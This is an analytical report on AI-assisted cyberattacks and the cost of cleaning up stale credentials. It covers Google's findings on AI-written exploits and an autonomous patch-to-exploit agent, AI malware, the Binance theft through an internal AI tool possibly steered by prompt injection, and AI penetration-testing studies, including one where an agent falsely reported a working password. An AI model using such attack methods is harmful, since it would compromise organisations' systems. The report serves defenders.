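A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the software's maker knows about it. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. It bypassed two-factor login on a popular open-source tool for administering systems through a web browser. The criminals planned to use it on many victims at once. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped them in time, and there are no known victims.

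Google inferred that AI was used because the code contained tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, though Google has high confidence that AI helped with both. Google notes that the flaw was a logic error, an exception the developer had written into the two-factor rule. Conventional scanners, which look for crashes and unsafe inputs, tend to miss such errors, but language models are good at spotting them.

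The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. Suppose a criminal has working passwords for 40 servers, half of which require a second factor. The criminal can get into 20 servers without the exploit and all 40 with it. If ten of the passwords belong to stale accounts, five on each kind of server, deleting those accounts prevents five break-ins without the exploit and ten with it, so in this example the exploit doubles the value of a basic precaution.

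### From patch to attack without a person

The November report describes a system called exploit_agent, which looks for flaws that software makers have just fixed. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) says the system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, works out what the flaw was, writes an exploit and runs it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole process without a person involved.

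Investigators found exploit_agent on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims, apparently including French media, entertainment and education websites. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and installing backdoors on websites, so the stolen data doesn't prove that exploit_agent broke into all of those sites. A comment in a configuration file calls it a "pilot". Otto describes an attack with no human involved at any stage, while Markovic makes the narrower claim that the operation needed no human to turn a patch into a working attack, which is still a concern for anyone who patches slowly.

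This is better evidence for faster patching than for credential hygiene. Verizon reported a median of 43 days for a complete fix, and a system like exploit_agent can start work as soon as the patch is public. Google's May report describes the North Korean group APT45 also using AI on known flaws, sending a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse them and check whether exploits worked.

Attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Otto reports these counts but doesn't say how many of the exploits involved AI. Many AI-written exploits don't work. After the makers of PHP, a widely used programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most of them failed. Checking them still takes up defenders' time. At half an hour each, 300 would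 take 150 hours.

Google says that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", and gives compromised credentials and unpatched systems as examples. Ordinary defences can still work against exotic attacks. For example, installing the patch stops exploit_agent's exploit just as it would stop one that a person wrote.

### Malware, prompt injection and cloned voices

The evidence for self-rewriting malware is thinner. In a 2025 list of malware with new AI features, Google described PROMPTFLUX, which uses a model to generate new code that disguises it, as experimental. In the same list, Google marked QUIETVAULT, the program that steals developers' tokens, as "observed in operations". In February 2026, Google described another family, HONESTCUE, as an experiment with code from its Gemini model. In its May report, Google still called this kind of malware "often experimental".

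Attackers have used AI-written code to disguise malware in real intrusions against Ukrainian organisations, but the code was generated before the attacks. Google found that two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, contained large amounts of harmless filler code that a model had probably written. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. The filler may help LONGSTREAM get past security software, but the program doesn't rewrite itself on the victim's machine.

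PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, comes closer to the popular idea of AI malware. It sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini, which returns the next place to tap. It can also record the victim's PIN or unlock pattern and use it later to get back into the phone. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing it in the official store. Google doesn't report how many people were affected.

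Google's May report mentions prompt injection mainly as a risk. It warns that carelessly written add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw could let attackers steal credentials this way. It also uses the term for attackers who trick their own chatbot into helping, for example by telling it to act as a security expert. That is a different problem for defenders, because the attacker hasn't hijacked a victim's AI.

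The most serious attack on AI software in the report was a theft of ordinary credentials. In March 2026, UNC6780, a credential-selling group also known as TeamPCP, claimed to have compromised several popular software projects, including LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models. The group planted a credential stealer that took cloud keys and GitHub tokens from the systems developers use to build software. It then made money from the stolen credentials by working with ransomware and extortion groups. Narrower permissions and quick revocation would limit the damage from such a theft, whether or not the credentials had anything to do with AI.

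The main deepfake case in the May report is a pro-Russian propaganda campaign called Operation Overload, which appears to have cloned real journalists' voices and added false messages to genuine videos. Attackers could use the same technology to phone a company's help desk, but they don't need a cloned voice to impersonate an employee the help desk has never met. Mandiant's 11% figure for voice phishing therefore doesn't measure the use of deepfakes.

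### What the "Mythos-ready" briefing recommends

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model with advanced hacking abilities, and Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so they could secure their software. Automox, a company that sells patching software, reports that the model found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that 72% of its exploit attempts succeeded.

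Five days later, *The “AI Vulnerability Storm”* (2026) set out how to build a "Mythos-ready" security programme. The briefing responded to what a model could do in its developer's hands, before any criminal was known to have it. A group of security professionals wrote it, led by Gadi Evron, Rich Mogull and Robert T. Lee. The Cloud Security Alliance, the training organisation SANS, the group [un]prompted and the OWASP GenAI Security Project, which works on the security of AI software, published it jointly.

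According to the SANS Institute (2026), more than 60 people contributed to the briefing, and more than 250 chief information security officers reviewed it in a single weekend. It contains a list of risks, 11 priority actions and material for presenting to a company's board. Jen Easterly, who had asked what AI really added to GTG-1002, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier both contributed. Their names give the briefing weight, but contributors may not agree with how it ranks every action, and reviewers had little time to object.

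The briefing supports its call for urgency with a fall in the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, from about 2.3 years in 2018 to about nine hours in 2026. Part of this fall may come from the method. If the figures group flaws by the year they became public, attackers have had eight years to exploit the 2018 flaws but only about four months to exploit the 2026 ones, so any exploit that takes longer than that can't yet appear in the 2026 figure. This can't explain the whole fall, because nine hours is far less than four months.

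The nine hours measure the time until somebody first exploits the flaw anywhere, not the time Larkfield has to install a patch. Attackers may reach Larkfield weeks later or never. Patching within ten days could therefore still prevent most of the harm, unless the attacker scans the whole internet at once.

According to a daily.dev summary of a GitGuardian post, the briefing also names three credential hygiene measures as critical controls: rotating secrets, governing the accounts that software uses, and planting decoy credentials. But the post also argues that credential hygiene belongs on the briefing's 45-day track and shouldn't rank below hardening a company's systems. GitGuardian would have little need to argue this if the briefing already put hygiene there, so the term "critical controls" probably overstates how highly the briefing ranks it.

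The value of a 45-day deadline depends on how quickly attackers find stale grants. By the removal formula given earlier, if attackers would misuse a grant at a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of misuse is about 1% within 45 days and 5% within 180, so the shorter deadline hardly matters. At a rate of 2 a year, the chances are 22% and 63%, and GitGuardian's proposal would be well worth the trouble. The briefing had good evidence in April that AI was speeding up exploits, but less that it was speeding up the misuse of forgotten credentials. Microsoft's reports on ARTEX and leaked secrets came half a year later.

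Decoys don't have this problem, because a decoy key works as an alarm whether thieves take a day or a year to find it. An agent that tries every key it finds is more likely to set off the alarm than a person who picks out a few. However, decoys don't remove any real credentials, and someone at Larkfield has to respond when one goes off.

### One briefing, several sales pitches

Companies have used the same briefing to promote different products. Automox presents it as a reason to improve patching, and GitGuardian as a reason to find leaked secrets and track software accounts, offering its own platform for both. Zscaler, a cloud security company, matches its technologies to all 11 priority actions. Larkfield can't decide what to buy first from the list alone, because a single supplier can claim to help with every item on it.

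GitGuardian's post also cites Verizon's 2025 report to call stolen credentials the most common way attackers get in, but they no longer ranked first in the 2026 report. The post says large companies have 25 to 50 software accounts per person. At that ratio, Larkfield would have 3,750 to 7,500. This estimate is useful for judging how many accounts there are to track, but not how many an attacker could use or how many nobody needs.

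Sellers of AI defences have the opposite interest. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the November findings together with Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini. Google gains if customers believe that only AI can keep up with AI, so its less convenient findings are more credible. These include the familiar mechanics of the intrusions and the conspicuous traces that the new attack frameworks leave. Similarly, GitGuardian's finding that owners don't revoke most leaked secrets promptly may well be true, but the opposite finding would be more persuasive coming from GitGuardian.

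### Worry and spending

More than 250 security chiefs spent part of a weekend reviewing the briefing, which is good evidence that they were worried. But none of this shows that companies have reallocated their budgets.

When security leaders are surveyed about which threat worries them most, many will probably name something new, because old problems are already part of the job. When they are asked what they plan to buy, they will name products or services. Removing old access grants mostly takes staff time, so a survey with both questions may still miss it.

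Suppose Larkfield spends $30,000 on a filter for AI-written phishing and has an employee work 40 hours, worth $2,000, removing old access grants. In a budget survey, 94% of the money would count as spending on an AI threat, or 100% if the survey left out staff time. But those 40 hours might be all the hygiene work Larkfield needs this year. The percentages don't show whether the next dollar would prevent more loss if spent on AI threats or on hygiene.

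Inconsistent labels also make spending hard to compare. A company that restricts what its AI assistant can read might report the cost as AI security, identity management or neither. A survey sponsor that sells identity products or AI defences would be tempted to count the cost in its own category. To show that priorities had changed, researchers would have to ask the same companies the same questions in both years, with worry, money and staff time as separate items.

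The record of what companies have fixed is a better guide than their statements. Most of the secrets GitGuardian found to be valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026, and Verizon found organisations falling further behind on patches in 2025. Neither finding suggests that companies were neglecting secrets to concentrate on patches, or the reverse. Both predate the briefing, so they are a baseline for judging its effect. If owners took the advice on secrets, GitGuardian's next test should show a much larger drop in the share that still work than the five or six points of the year before.

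Large thefts can also affect security budgets. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) predicts that the theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, will lead to emergency spending on security. It gives no budget figures, and it calls the loss "nine-figure", which is too low by a factor of at least six. Companies may still spend more because of the theft, but what they should buy depends on how the thieves got in.

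### The theft from Binance

North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance in late October 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Binance traced the attack to June. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to infect two Binance engineers' computers. They eventually drained the money through a third engineer's computer.

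On 20 October, the attackers used one of Binance's own AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that this was the only new element. "The new thing here is not that the attacker had AI," he said. He listed the other steps and said none of them required an AI model.

| Step in Segal's account | Did it need AI? | Basic measure that might have helped |
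|---|---|---|
| Fake recruiter and malicious file | No | Run strangers' code only on a disposable virtual machine |
| Tampered tool for installing software | No | Install software only from approved sources |
| Reused credentials | No | Limit what each credential can reach, and revoke it once theft is suspected |
| Binance's internal AI tool | Yes, the victim's | Limit which computers the tool can reach |
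| Overly broad permission to deploy software | No | Narrow the permission or require a second person's approval |

Three of these five measures are at least partly credential hygiene, so the case supports narrowing permissions, but not a search for forgotten accounts. Nothing Segal describes suggests that the credentials were stale or orphaned, and the engineers were at work and presumably used theirs every day. Scheduled rotation might not have helped much either, even over four months, because an intruder who still controls an engineer's computer can often copy the new credential as easily as the old one. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that after the theft, Binance rebuilt systems and cancelled credentials connected to the affected engineers.

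Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, emphasised the attackers' AI instead, and said that AI was making hacking "so much easier now". He was speaking generally, although 24/7 Wall St. treats the remark as an explanation of this theft. By contrast, Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to turbocharge such attacks soon. Segal's claim doesn't rule out that AI helped, because a step that doesn't require AI can still be easier with it. A model could have written the fake recruiter's messages, for example. Zhao and Segal also both have an interest in how the theft is explained. It is less embarrassing for Binance if new technology made the theft possible, and Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity during Zoom calls, which could include fake interviews.

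Cheaper attempts probably made little difference to whether anyone attacked Binance. With $6.3 billion to gain, even a 0.1% chance of success is worth $6.3 million on average. A North Korean team could have spent months on the attack at old labour costs and still expected a profit. Under the cost model, AI agents should matter most for victims like Larkfield, which were not worth that much work before.

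Segal also suggests a cheap precaution unrelated to AI or credentials. A company can promise in advance not to punish employees who report running a malicious file during a fake interview. These employees have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search on a company laptop. Segal doesn't claim that an engineer at Binance kept quiet. An early report would give a company more time to respond than any rotation schedule could.

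### An AI tool with standing access

Binance's AI tool shows why dividing threats into exotic and basic can mislead. If the tool could reach other engineers' computers at any time, it was an account with too much standing access. That is a very old problem, even though an attack through a company's own AI sounds exotic.

The right defence depends on how the attackers controlled the tool, which Segal doesn't explain. If they used prompt injection, planting instructions in something the tool read, a filter for hidden instructions might have caught it. If they gave the tool orders from an engineer's compromised account, such a filter would have been useless, because the orders would have appeared to come from an authorised user. Limiting the tool's access would have helped in both cases.

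Suppose Larkfield has an AI assistant that can install software on all 150 of its computers, and uses it for installations about ten times a month. If the permission lasts an hour each time, the assistant has it for ten hours a month instead of about 730. This helps a lot against a thief who takes over the assistant at a random moment and has to act immediately. But attackers who stay for months, as they did at Binance, can wait for the next installation. Restricting the assistant to five computers at a time would limit the damage even then, although an update to all 150 would take 30 rounds.

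Companies may overlook such a tool because of how they divide the work. The AI team might test whether the assistant obeys hidden instructions while the accounts team reviews employees and old service accounts, and neither checks what the assistant can access. AI tools also add to the ordinary backlog. GitGuardian reports that leaks of credentials for AI services on public GitHub rose 81% in 2025, more than twice the rate for all secrets. Each leaked key needs an owner who can revoke it, whichever budget pays for the work.

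## What it costs to remove stale grants and orphaned accounts

### Why companies leave them in place

Many companies find old access but don't remove it. GitGuardian's article *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes teams that know a key has leaked but are afraid to revoke it. A security engineer can see that the key works and is dangerous, but usually can't tell which services would fail without it. The developers who know are busy, and an alert that contains only a file path and the type of secret tends to end up in their backlog.

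The question gets harder as an account picks up new jobs. Ramnath (2026), in *Remove standing access before AI agents exploit it*, gives the example of a service account that starts with read access to a test database. It then gets write permission for a new workflow, a credential for the software release system, and a key for monitoring live systems. Each addition makes sense at the time, but no single team has approved the total. Ramnath works for 1Password, which sells tools for controlling such access.

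Nobody has much reason to volunteer for the clean-up either. According to ISACA's article, vendors keep their access after a contract ends "because nobody wants the ticket". Whoever takes the ticket gets the blame if something breaks and little credit if nothing does. Suppose an administrator removes 100 unused accounts, and each removal has a 1% chance of causing an outage and is worth an average of $200 to the company after all costs. The company gains $20,000 on average, but the administrator has a 63% chance of causing at least one outage and can't show that the removals prevented a break-in.

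The security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all defensive problems are political problems" applies to this clean-up. Dave Chismon quotes it in *One does not simply defend agentically*, a blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and contrasts these problems with the mostly technical ones that attackers face. An attacker with a working credential doesn't need another department's agreement to use it. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC also blames "tech on the cheap" for longstanding weaknesses that AI can now uncover, so some of the clean-up bill is money that organisations saved earlier.

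A manager can change the administrator's incentives by accepting some outages in advance. If removing 2,000 accounts will probably cause 20 outages and the company has budgeted for them, the first outage is an expected cost.

### What the official advice asks for

On 30 October 2026, Google published guidance from Mandiant and its own threat intelligence group on dealing with intrusions by ARTEX and similar frameworks. A month later came CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It refers readers to the Google guidance and has a much shorter list of its own. CISA puts reducing internet exposure and patching first. Its measures for accounts and credentials come in this order:

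1. Use multi-factor login that resists phishing, and get rid of older ways of logging in.
2. Give every account, role and process only the permissions it needs. CISA specifically includes service principals.
3. Rehearse plans for compromised identities, abused API permissions and exposed secrets.
4. Name the people who may act to contain an attack, using steps that the organisation has already approved and tested.

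CISA doesn't list deleting unused accounts as a separate measure. The second measure implies it, since an account that nobody uses needs no permissions. But a company could spend months narrowing the permissions of its busiest accounts and never look for the forgotten ones.

The fourth measure is for Larkfield to decide now that whoever is on duty may disable the invoice program's account without asking. Better alarms can't shorten the time it takes to make that decision during an attack. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, quotes Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems: "The decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour." Storm-3168's deletions took about seven minutes. Deciding in advance avoids most of the hour's delay, but it requires a meeting, and an occasional false alarm will make the invoices a day late.

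Roth argues for "defensive minimalism", which means limiting what attackers can reach to the capabilities people need for their jobs. His reason, which matches the cost model, is that agents make it practical to examine targets that skilled attackers used to ignore. Finding out what people need is the expensive part, because a company often has to do it one account at a time.

### Removing one grant and one service account

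Larkfield wants to revoke Joan's grant to the old booking tool and remove a service account that a contractor set up to send payroll totals to the company's tax adviser. Nobody is sure whether the account still does anything. The times below for each step are invented, and labour costs $80 an hour.

| Step | Joan's grant | Tax account |
|---|---|---|
| Find it | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Identify the owner | 1 minute | 2 hours |
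| Check use | 3 minutes | 1 hour |
| Narrow its permissions | Skip | 30 minutes |
| Disable it | Skip | 10 minutes |
| Wait | Skip | 10 minutes of work over a year |
| Delete it | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 10 minutes, or $13 | 4 hours 10 minutes, or $333 |

A search can miss an account because everyone assumes a newer rule took care of it. *From a Leaked Pipeline Credential to Bulk Data* (Stevens, 2026) describes a service account key that gave access to a company's data warehouse. The company had blocked the creation of new keys, but this one was older than the block and still worked.

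Joan's name is on her grant, so finding its owner takes a minute. The contractor who made the tax account has left, so someone has to write to the finance team, the tax adviser and perhaps the contractor. A manager who has never heard of the account may approve its removal just to be done with the question.

Logs of recent use help but rarely go back far enough. If Larkfield keeps 30 days of logs, they have about an 8% chance of including a job that runs once a year and a 33% chance of including one that runs quarterly. Keeping 13 months of logs would cover both, but Larkfield has to start keeping them before it needs them.

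Narrowing permissions reduces the possible harm while Larkfield is still investigating. But it has the same weakness as the logs, because a permission that is rarely needed can look unnecessary. A backup program, for example, may need its permission to write files only when the company has to restore something.

Disabling the tax account provides most of the security benefit immediately, because a thief would first have to take over an administrator account that can re-enable it. Deleting it removes that remaining risk and shortens the list for the next review, but there is little reason to hurry.

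Suppose the account sends its totals every January. If Larkfield disables it in March and deletes it in April, nobody notices the mistake for nine months, and then someone has to rebuild the contractor's work from nothing. If the account has only been disabled, turning it back on in January takes ten minutes. The wait between disabling and deleting an account should be as long as the longest cycle in the business, usually a year. A two-week wait is enough for a program that runs every night, but it would miss almost all of the annual jobs.

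Joan's grant doesn't need any of this caution, because she can accept the consent screen again if she wants the old tool back. But removing the grant doesn't delete the vendor's existing copies of the calendar entries.

### A budget for 2,000 leftovers

Suppose a company larger than Larkfield has 2,000 grants and accounts that seem to be unused. Reviewing each takes half an hour on average, which is roughly right if nine in ten are like Joan's grant and one in ten is like the tax account. At $80 an hour, the review costs $80,000. If 1% of the removals cause an outage, at $5,000 each, the 20 outages add another $100,000. The total is $180,000, or $90 per item. (The $200 in Larkfield's earlier example was for finding and removing a single grant, without the savings of doing it in bulk.)

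If a breach would cost the company $5 million, the work pays for itself when it cuts the chance of a breach by 3.6 percentage points. The table shows how that threshold changes with the outage rate and the cost of a breach.

| Removals that cause an outage | Total cost | Needed cut, $1 million breach | Needed cut, $5 million breach | Needed cut, $20 million breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $90,000 | 9 points | 1.8 points | 0.45 points |
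| 1% | $180,000 | 18 points | 3.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 5% | $580,000 | 58 points | 11.6 points | 2.9 points |

The outage rate matters a lot, and the company can't learn it from a small trial. If it removes 100 accounts without an outage, the true rate could still be 3%, because at that rate about one in 20 such trials would have no outages. At 3%, the full clean-up would cost $380,000, and the threshold for a $5 million breach would be 7.6 percentage points.

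The labour estimate also depends heavily on how many items are like the tax account. If three in ten were, the average review would take 82 minutes, and the labour alone would cost about $219,000.

Even at half an hour each, the review takes 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks for one person. Attackers will still have tools throughout that time. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), copies of ARTEX still circulate even though its developer withdrew it, and in early November researchers found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed to the internet. Some of those may belong to legitimate testers.

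The company will also have to keep cleaning up, at a cost of about $36,000 a year if another 400 items go stale each year. ISACA recommends reviewing privileged access to the most important systems monthly and ordinary access quarterly, and tracking the number of orphaned accounts. If that number rises after a big clean-up, the company is creating orphaned accounts faster than it removes them.

### Is a cut of 3.6 points realistic?

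Suppose the company has a 20% chance of a $5 million breach over the next five years. If attackers use stolen credentials at some stage in 39% of such breaches, as in Verizon's data, the company has a 7.8% chance of a breach involving stolen credentials. Nobody knows how many of these involve a stale credential. If half do, removing every stale credential reduces the chance of a breach by up to 3.9 points. That reduction is worth up to $195,000, slightly more than the $180,000 the company would spend. If only 5% do, the reduction is at most 0.39 points, worth $19,500, and the company would lose most of the $180,000.

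The company can improve its odds by handling the 200 software accounts separately from employees' grants. Removing the software accounts will probably take most of the labour and cause nearly all of the outages, because employees can restore their own grants.

| Part of the list | Labour | Cost of outages | Needed cut, $5 million breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 grants like Joan's | $24,000 | None | 0.5 points |
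| 200 software accounts, deleted without waiting | $67,000 | $100,000 | 3.3 points |
| 200 software accounts, disabled for a year first | $67,000 | $10,000 | 1.5 points |

The last row assumes that the same 20 outages happen but cost only $500 each, because someone can quickly turn the account back on. The wait saves the company $90,000, which is more than it spends on all the labour for those accounts.

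Suppose the grants and the software accounts each account for half of the risk, and stale credentials play a part in 20% of breaches that involve stolen credentials. Removing either group then cuts the company's chance of a breach by about 0.8 percentage points, which is enough to justify removing the grants but not the software accounts. If faster attackers double the company's chance of a breach, the cut rises to just under 1.6 points for each group, and the software accounts become worth removing too, provided the company disables them before removing them.

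These cuts are upper limits because attackers can switch to active accounts. But removal also prevents losses smaller than a $5 million breach, and its benefit can last longer than five years. The even split of the risk is a guess. Someone who knows the company's systems could do better by finding the software accounts that can read everyone's mail or delete storage, and starting with those.

Ranking secrets only by whether they still work would be simpler, but a poor substitute. GitGuardian reports in The Hacker News that teams using this test alone miss 46% of critical secrets. It recommends also considering what a secret gives access to and whether it has leaked publicly.

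### Accounts that somebody still needs

Deletion isn't an option for the account behind Larkfield's nightly invoices, so the company has to choose among controls that leave it working.

| Control | When the company pays | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Once per account, plus a search for new leftovers | Use any other account |
| Scheduled rotation | At every change of the secret | Act before the next change, or copy the new secret |
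| Short-lived credentials | Mostly at the start, to rebuild the program | Take over the program's computer and request a new credential |
| Narrower permissions | At the start and whenever the job changes | Misuse whatever the job needs |
| Decoy credentials | A little at the start, then whenever an alarm goes off | Use a real credential without touching a decoy |

Rotating a secret costs little each time, but the cost adds up. If changing a secret by hand takes half an hour, at a labour cost of $40, and has a 1% chance of causing a $5,000 outage, each change costs $90 on average. Quarterly changes over five years cost $1,800, while deleting an account that nobody needs costs $90 once. Software that changes secrets automatically would save most of the labour, but a program that doesn't pick up the new secret can still fail.

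With short-lived credentials, the program gets a new credential for each job, and it expires soon afterwards. Ramnath argues that by the time a thief tries such a credential, it no longer works. This works well against the thefts of long-lived OAuth tokens that Google Cloud describes. If rebuilding the invoice program to use short-lived credentials takes two days, it costs $1,280 in labour plus $50 for the risk of an outage, and becomes cheaper than quarterly rotation by hand in a little under four years. But the service that issues the credentials has to verify the program's identity, and an intruder who controls the program's computer can often pass the same check. An intruder who breaks into the issuing service may gain much more access.

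Tighter controls can also lead people to create more poorly managed credentials. ISACA's article describes people who respond to extra prompts and slow approvals by saving tokens in notes, sharing administrator passwords or creating side accounts. If Larkfield takes a week to approve a replacement for each account it removes, it may end up with credentials that are harder to find than the old ones. ISACA therefore advises making access requests quick and predictable, with standard bundles of permissions for each job.

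When a secret in daily use leaks, GitGuardian advises teams to "revoke last, never first": issue a replacement, store it in a vault, switch every program to it, watch for failures, and only then revoke the old secret and confirm that it no longer works. This order prevents outages but leaves the leaked secret valid during the switch.

Suppose the switch takes two days, an outage would cost $5,000, and misuse of the secret would cost $50,000. If the secret is in public code and a thief needs a day on average to use it, the chance of misuse during the switch is 86%, for an expected loss of about $43,000. That is far more than the outage would cost, so the company should revoke the secret immediately. If the secret leaked only in a private chat, where a thief would take two years on average, the expected loss is about $140, and switching before revoking, as GitGuardian advises, is clearly better.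 The "never first" rule for revocation is therefore bad advice for leaks in public code, which agents find fastest.

### Has the work reduced breaches?

Measured results from companies that have done this work are scarce, and the most specific one comes from SPHERE, which sells an "identity hygiene" platform. SPHERE says it cut orphaned accounts by a median of 80% in the first 30 days, according to a summary by NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes analysis and courses on software identities. The summary doesn't include how many customers the figure covers or how many outages they had.

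The number of orphaned accounts also falls whether someone deletes an account or enters a manager's name in its owner field. Both are progress, since a named owner can at least answer questions, but only deletion keeps a thief from using the account. If a customer with 1,000 orphaned accounts assigned owners to 750 and deleted 50, it would achieve the 80% reduction but remove only 5% of the access.

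The ConnectWise shutdown suggests that revoking access in a crisis costs much more in lost service than in labour. But most customers presumably still needed the application, so the case is a poor guide to the cost of removing an application that nobody uses.

The effect on breaches would be hard to measure directly. Suppose companies have a 10% chance of a breach in a given year and a clean-up lowers it to 6.4%, the 3.6-point reduction used in the budget. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in one year, researchers would need about 900 companies that did the clean-up and 900 similar ones that didn't. A single company can't tell from its own breach record whether the money was well spent, because a year without a breach is the most likely outcome with or without the clean-up.

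Before and after the clean-up, a company could ask testers to start from an ordinary employee's account and count how many important systems they can reach. If the number falls from 40 to 10, the company has good evidence that an intruder could reach less, but the test doesn't show how likely an intrusion is. If the company also records the hours the clean-up takes and the outages it causes, it can replace the two weakest guesses in its budget with measurements.

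### Letting an AI tool make the list

AI tools could do much of the reading that makes the clean-up slow. A tool could compare sign-in logs, code and staff records, suggest an owner for each account, and list the reasons an account appears to be unneeded. Microsoft sells an AI tool with a related purpose. *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) describes how the tool turns a single article about a threat into checks of a company's exposure and a prioritised list of fixes.

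Suppose such a tool cuts the average review time for each of the 2,000 items from 30 minutes to six, which saves $64,000 in labour. If it also raises the outage rate from 1% to 2%, the 20 extra outages cost $100,000, and the company loses $36,000 overall. The tool saves money only if it causes fewer than 13 extra outages, which means raising the outage rate by less than 0.64 percentage points.

An average also hides the worst case. ISACA's article warns that a company that lets a model deactivate accounts without guardrails "will take down production", and that models don't understand month-end or why the finance chief insists on keeping one old application. As with the tax account, the tool works from the same short logs as a person, so even a confident explanation of why an account is unused can be wrong.

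ISACA's rule is that AI can recommend high-impact changes but people should decide on them. Following it costs little if the company applies it selectively. If people spend half an hour on each of the 200 software accounts and six minutes on each of the 1,800 grants, the labour costs $22,400. The company keeps most of the saving and still has a person ask the finance team about January.

The tool needs its own access, and a tool that can disable any account in the company would be very useful to an intruder. Taking an inventory requires only read permission. Larkfield could give the tool that permission alone and have an administrator remove the accounts and grants, so that an intruder who took over the tool would get a list of the weakest accounts but couldn't disable anything. The list is still worth protecting, since it would save an attacker from having to search.

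## Whether cheaper attempts favour attackers or defenders

An AI tool that lists Larkfield's forgotten accounts for an administrator could also list them for a thief. Agents make both jobs cheaper, so Larkfield's risk depends on which side gains more. Most measurements so far are of agents attacking networks, usually ones that nobody was defending.

### An agent against ten professionals

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten professional testers look for weaknesses in a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines and were in daily use. The researchers gave each participant a student's level of access and compared up to ten hours of work. Serious or technically difficult findings earned more points.

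They also built their own agent system, ARTEMIS. A supervising model assigns tasks to other agents, up to eight at once in this test, and a checking step tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. One version used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and another used only OpenAI's GPT-5.

| | ARTEMIS, mixed models | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | Ten professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
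| Rank by score | 2nd | 7th | 1st to 13th |
| Valid findings | 9 of 11 (82%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 3 to 13 each |
| Cost per hour | $59 | $18 | About $60 |
| Cost per valid finding, over ten hours | $66 | $30 | $87 on average |

The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about as much as a professional. The paper's abstract mentions the second place and a cost of $18 an hour, but the lower cost is for a different version. On these figures, the agents cut the cost of a valid finding by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.9, far less than the fiftyfold drop assumed in the cost model. The researchers paid each professional a flat $2,000, but even at that price the saving is less than tenfold. The agents' costs also leave out the researcher who watched them throughout. On the other hand, the models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones.

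ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms than the professionals, eight of whom, out of ten, submitted nothing invalid. It once reported that a default password had worked when the server had only sent ARTEMIS back to the login page. False reports about passwords do an attacker little harm, as in the GTG-1002 campaign, but a company that hires a tester has to pay someone to check them.

The agents did well with leads that the human professionals had dropped. One professional noticed a directory server worth investigating but never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS sent an agent to investigate as soon as it found something similar. Both versions of ARTEMIS also got into an old Dell controller for managing servers remotely. The professionals gave up on it because its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not load the login page, and only that inconvenience had protected it from them.

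The test didn't measure how well agents cope with resistance. The university's IT staff knew about it and approved actions that they would normally have blocked.

### A company network for $168

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has agents attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps, which include scouting, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials and moving between machines, and end with stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

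In August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the range. According to AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 with the same computing budget by February 2026, and a tenfold increase in the budget improved results by up to 59%. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

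A long run on these ranges is cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. But none of these four models finished The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the cheapest, did worse than a Claude model released seven months earlier, so an attacker who chooses a model by price alone may fail.

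The Last Ones is also an easy target. The agent starts inside the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

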